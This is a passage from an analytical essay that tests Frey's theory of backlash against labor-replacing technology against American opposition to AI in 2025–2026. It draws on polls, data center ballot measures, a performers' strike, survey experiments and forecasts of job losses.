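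He does not measure status loss, but the 2017 Pew survey gives some indirect evidence of it. Among workers who had lost jobs, pay or hours to automation, 34 percent said that technology had made their work less interesting, compared with 11 percent of other workers. The survey also suggests that professionals might take a loss of status badly because they are used to benefiting from technology. Only 2 percent of college graduates said that none of six common workplace technologies had helped their careers, compared with 24 percent of workers who had not gone beyond high school. Professionals are also well placed to organize, since many belong to professional bodies and some write the rules of their own trades.

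### Can democracies correct course sooner?

In 2019 Frey treated the vote mainly as a danger to technology, but at Davos he stressed the benefits of voting. He said the gains from Britain's factories took around seven decades to reach the broader population, but democratic countries have "more mechanisms for self-correction". His example was the United States in the late nineteenth century, when public anger at corruption and monopolies led to a professional civil service under the Pendleton Act and then to the Sherman Antitrust Act.

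The example is only mildly encouraging. Frey said that this correction "played out over several decades", and he could only hope for a quicker one with AI. It also dealt with the power of large companies and did little for people whose trades had disappeared. Still, the example shows that voters can change who gains from a technology without stopping it.

That is the outcome Frey wants. He accepts that AI carries real risks and needs some regulation, but he warns that rules as heavy as those for medicines would leave only a few companies able to compete. On a podcast by Info-Tech Research Group, an IT advisory firm, he mocked the message the industry uses to win people over: at best AI will take your job, at worst it will kill you, but please don't regulate it.

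### Would Frey's remedies buy consent?

Frey and Rahbari propose better education, more training and help finding work, more housing where new jobs are appearing, transport links to struggling regions, and fewer occupations that require a license. They cite evidence that the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings in the United States, has increased employment among single parents and improved their children's schooling, and that investment in early childhood education returns 7 to 10 percent a year. In *The Technology Trap*, Frey also supports wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one.

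Most of these policies would help people other than those likely to object. A tax credit for low earners does nothing for an accountant whose salary falls from high to middling. Early education benefits today's small children, so a displaced worker of fifty would be in much the same position as the hand-loom weaver whose grandchildren prospered. New housing and training are most useful to the young, who can move and have decades to use a new skill. In the New York Times essay, Frey similarly urges cities to attract talented residents and new industries, and criticizes Detroit for spending its money on supporting the old ones. That may well be the best way to restore growth, but it offers little to the people who worked in the old industries.

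Wage insurance comes closest to compensating the losers for what they have lost, but it usually covers only part of the loss for a limited time, and only for people who find another job. It would be least adequate for well-paid professionals, and payments cannot restore lost status.

Looser licensing would help displaced workers enter another trade, but it could also create new opponents, because licenses protect the incomes and standing of people already in a profession, much as guild rules did. Lawyers or accountants who feared AI would have a second reason to object if the government let in more competitors at the same time.

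Compensation may also be less popular than restriction. In the 2017 Pew survey, 60 percent of Americans said they would support a guaranteed income if machines could do many human jobs, including 77 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans. 85 percent supported limiting machines to dangerous and unhealthy work, including large majorities in both parties.

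## Whether the opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026 fits Frey's account

There was plenty of opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026, especially in the United States. The campaign that won most often was against data centers, and its supporters talked mainly about electricity bills, water and pollution. If Frey is right, the main opponents should instead be people who expect to lose work to AI, and they should target the uses that replace them and succeed where they hold power.

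### What Americans told pollsters

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held this view, with the share at 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. Another 8 percent thought AI was moving too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

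Fear for jobs is therefore common, but it is mixed with a fear of losing control of the technology, which Frey's theory does not cover. A truck driver in rural Minnesota whom the reporters interviewed had both fears. He worried most that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own, but he also brought up *The Terminator*.

Young people are the most worried, which fits Frey's first premise fairly well, since they have most of their careers ahead of them. In March, seven in ten respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected AI to cut jobs, and Generation Z was the most pessimistic. Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. An opinion piece in Newsday cites a poll in which 40 percent of Americans feared losing theirs to technology, up from 28 percent two years earlier.

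People also have grievances about AI other than job loss. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29 percent were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24 percent about blackouts and 21 percent about jobs. The ranking probably depends partly on the answers offered, since few people would think of blackouts unprompted. Still, electricity mattered a great deal in elections.

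### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters opposed data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, on almost every local measure about them. CNBC counted 41 of these measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Citizens, rather than officials, initiated more than half of the measures, and 77 percent of voters voted against data centers.

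The measures differed in strength. Ohio had 21 of them, as Trapnell (2026) shows in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centers outright, while four more banned only those using over 25 megawatts of power. In Illinois, some of the questions were advisory. Towns that hold such votes are likely to have organized opponents already, but in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

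Losing work to AI was not prominent among the many reasons voters and organizers gave. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door. Campaigners in Black neighborhoods objected to pollution, building on an earlier fight over Elon Musk's xAI facility in Memphis. Elsewhere people worried about water, noise and how much land the buildings take up. In Texas they also resented a sales tax exemption whose projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion, according to research cited by Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. An organizer in El Paso told her that rural voters saw the same politicians closing schools and giving billions to data centers. The industry had the better local argument on jobs, because a new data center brings at least some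 work, along with investment and property tax.

A higher utility bill does leave a household poorer, so Frey could stretch his first premise to cover it. The Politico poll suggests that people are sensitive to higher bills. In the poll, 37 percent of respondents favored a new data center nearby and 28 percent opposed it. Support fell to 23 percent if the data center would add $5 a month to their energy costs, and to 12 percent if it would add $50.

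But stretching the premise this way loses most of what made it distinctive. Frey's theory is about workers replaced by machines. A household pays the same extra $5 whether the computers in a nearby data center replace accountants or help them. Noise and dirty air are even harder to fit into the theory.

Frey's claim about political power fits the opposition much better. Residents could vote on what companies built near them, and they voted to stop it. No major candidate offered to limit robots in 2016, but in 2026 Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his Senate campaign in Ohio and won. Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium, was elected governor of Texas. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) describes a sweep by Democrats who had campaigned on the issue. These candidates also ran on other issues, so their victories are much weaker evidence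 than the local measures, which were only about data centers.

### Opposition at work, and one violent attack

The strike by video game performers in the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025, best matches Frey's account. The performers stopped work largely over AI that could copy their voices and movements. They expected to lose work and pay, they objected to a replacing technology, and their union was strong enough to hold out for almost a year. The contract they ratified in July 2025 required companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica and to disclose how they used it, but did not ban the technology.

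Legislators have mostly taken up a different complaint, about how employers use AI to manage workers. The political scientist Andrew Hall collected three years of state AI bills for his Free Systems essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published in May 2026. Most of the bills about labor would limit how employers use AI to monitor staff or to decide whom to hire and fire. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, argues that the politics of AI at work extends beyond compensating people for lost jobs, to supervision, evaluation and authority. Frey's theory offers no particular reason why a warehouse worker managed by software would object, since that worker still has a job and may earn the same as before.

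Some workers also appear to be resisting AI more quietly. *What history can teach us about AI backlash* (Wyler, 2026) summarizes a Swiss newspaper report that nearly 30 percent of knowledge workers in the United States, Britain and Europe, and 44 percent of Generation Z, are sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. This "sabotage" may resemble machine breaking, but it could also mean something as mild as not using a tool, and people may avoid a tool because it works badly.

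Violence has been rare. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a man from Texas and later investigated whether a woman had helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). The suspect's mental health came up at a July hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The case is poor evidence for or against Frey's account, because the machine breakers he describes were groups of workers defending a trade.

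### Experiments on the job motive

Polls and ballots cannot show how much of the opposition comes from fear for jobs. Several groups of researchers have tried to isolate that motive by randomly assigning people to see different versions of the same story.

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, asked 3,500 Americans to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 people because of new technology, offshoring or bankruptcy. Support for having politicians prevent the layoffs was 9 percentage points higher when the cause was technology than when it was bankruptcy, and 14 points higher when it was offshoring. Offshoring also made people more favorable to leaders willing to ignore rules or use force, but technology did not. The survey ran in the winter of 2021 to 2022, so voters already saw automation as a political matter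 before ChatGPT existed.

In a larger experiment in November 2023, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians about AI and offshoring for *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization* (2025). They wrote 81 scenarios with different effects on prices and on several kinds of job. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and increased data science jobs by 25 percent. Each person judged four scenarios, either all about AI or all about offshoring. Respondents reacted to changes in prices at least as strongly as to changes in employment, and they preferred AI to offshoring, especially if they were Democrats.

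That fits poorly with Frey's account, because the same people had ranked losing their jobs as their greatest fear about AI. Many of them would apparently accept some job losses in return for cheaper goods. However, people may accept that trade-off more easily in a survey, where the lost jobs belong to hypothetical factory workers.

Magistro and her co-authors described the policy results in *The Coming AI Backlash*, an October 2025 article in Foreign Affairs. Support for retraining was highest, averaging about 4 on a scale from one to five, and regulating AI came second. Immigration restrictions averaged 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2. Among Republicans, however, immigration restrictions were the most popular response, at 4.0. They warn that politicians may answer AI layoffs by keeping out foreigners, which would do nothing to stop companies adopting AI. Similarly, in 2016, places with more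 robots swung toward a candidate who talked about trade and immigration.

Magistro also divides the respondents into "complementers", who think AI will make workers more productive and create jobs, and "substituters", who think it will replace them. In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, she says substituters are keener on robot taxes and immigration limits, while complementers prefer retraining and social insurance. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on 6,056 people in the same two countries, similarly reports that those who see AI as a threat favor policies that delay job losses over ones that help workers adapt. The two groups' views correspond closely to Frey's distinction between enabling and replacing technologies. That distinction may describe what people believe about AI better than it classifies the technology. But the beliefs also follow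 party lines, and some people may have taken their view of AI from their party.

Even people who fear for jobs may not act on that fear. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin, reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents saw an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician, and others saw no statement. In the group that saw no statement, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table gives the effect of each statement in percentage points.

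| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to act, which would explain why parties have avoided it. Their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic politician's statement, which is the relevant one for a backlash, increased support for intervention but neither reduced nor increased petition signing. The effects on policy views had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later. Stated views also rarely led to action, as only about 3 percent of the full sample signed a petition.

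The statements did not make people think their own jobs were at greater risk. Battiston and colleagues take this to mean that people worry more about jobs in society than about their own, which goes against Frey's first premise. But they also cite an experiment that supports the premise, in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of an AI model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected the workers' support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for redistribution. A threat to people's own work may therefore matter a good deal once they can see it, and few had seen it by late 2024.

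In a sample of 1,498 British workers, *What is Work For?* (2026) finds that among those who value work for community or status, believing that AI will replace their job is linked to more left-wing economic views. This gives some support to Frey's suggestion that loss of status could drive resistance, but the link is small and concerns views on redistribution rather than on limiting AI.

### Will a larger backlash follow?

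Forecasts of the backlash depend heavily on forecasts of job losses. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. In an article also titled *The Coming AI Backlash*, he notes that leading models' capabilities have been doubling about every four months since 2024. At that rate, the best models would be 250 times more capable by the election. McGuire argues that productivity figures will not console people who lose their livelihoods.

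McGuire is more convincing on the speed of AI progress than on how quickly better models will lead to job losses, since companies have to reorganize work around them. He himself leaves open how far the losses will spread. He also expects anger about hacking, biological weapons and government surveillance, but a backlash over those issues would do little to confirm Frey's account.

Hall predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. He admits that the threshold is arbitrary, but he bases it on recent estimates, which suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Two points would have been enough to change the result in 2024.

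In May 2026, Hall saw hardly any sign of AI in the employment figures. Even the trouble facing recent graduates, which Frey pointed to in 2025, began before ChatGPT. Their unemployment rate overtook that of all workers in late 2018, four years before its release. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly, which might barely reach Hall's threshold. But Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned of 10 to 20 percent within five years, which would far exceed it.

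If AI does eliminate jobs, the anger could spread well beyond the people who lose them. Hall cites research suggesting that voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing, including friends and neighbors. A voter with a secure job might turn against AI because their daughter cannot find her first job. This would address a weakness in Frey's argument, which needs a majority of voters to resist AI but attributes their resistance to personal loss.

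The economic historian Joachim Voth, who co-wrote the study of the Swing riots, doubts that unrest is close. In Wyler's summary, he says that large-scale job losses have to come first, and that the people affected must share strong interests at the same time and place. The farm laborers of 1830 shared such interests, but today's graphic designers, lawyers and programmers have different employers and different prospects. Voth also says that mass job losses may never happen ("perhaps they never will").

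His conditions are persuasive for riots but probably too strict for elections, because scattered people can vote the same way without finding one another. The conditions do help explain why data centers became the target. Residents near a proposed site face the same building at the same time, often share a utility, and can meet in the same hall. People who fear for their jobs have no equivalent place to gather unless they belong to a union, as the performers did.

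Another disagreement is over how much voters care. Hall does not count bad feeling as a backlash until people demand concrete, punitive policies, and in the spring he saw few such demands. When Fox News asked Americans in April to name the most important issue, no more than 1 percent could have said AI. Eric Levitz had made the skeptical case the previous December in Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025), against Democrats who wanted their party to be loudly anti-AI. The November results count somewhat against both of them, because a ban on data centers is a very concrete demand. Hall could fairly reply that the demand is not about jobs. He cites the writer Matthew Yglesias's view that much of the movement consists of people who don't want large buildings near their homes.

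*History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, accepts that the opposition is real but argues that it will lose. The Luddites numbered a few thousand at most, in a country with as many as a million textile workers, and most other people stood to gain from cheaper cloth. AI may likewise leave junior lawyers with less work, but everyone else will pay lower legal fees. The experiment by Magistro and colleagues supports this argument, because respondents gave prices at least as much weight as jobs.

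So far, though, many Americans associate AI with electricity prices, which they believe are rising. They get an electricity bill every month, while cheap legal advice is still only a promise. The essay also concedes that AI threatens professionals who have far more influence over politics and the media than the Luddites had. Its argument holds only if the losers remain a minority. If AI replaced workers across most occupations at once, the people who benefited from lower prices would also lose the salaries they need to pay them.

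### Would restrictions stop AI or only move it?

The residents who defeated data centers have not stopped anyone from using AI. A law firm in Piqua can still use a model that runs on computers in another state. The machine breakers of Wiltshire could not stop the gig mill elsewhere either, and their county lost trade to Yorkshire as a result. An Ohio town that turns away a data center gives up some tax revenue and construction work, but its businesses can still use AI, so it has less reason than Wiltshire had to reverse its decision.

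Local bans could therefore last and multiply without protecting any jobs. They would affect AI only if developers ran short of places to build, which would make computing scarcer and more expensive. McGuire notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt the building of data centers nationwide until there are tough rules. That would have a greater effect, though companies could still build abroad and existing data centers would keep running.

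The restrictions most relevant to Frey's theory are those on the use of AI at work. Hall expects voters to demand these if mass layoffs come, such as a halt to AI in particular sectors or a rule that workers must consent before a company automates their jobs. The performers' contract already contains a narrow version of the consent rule, but it covers only one trade, and the performers won it by striking rather than voting.
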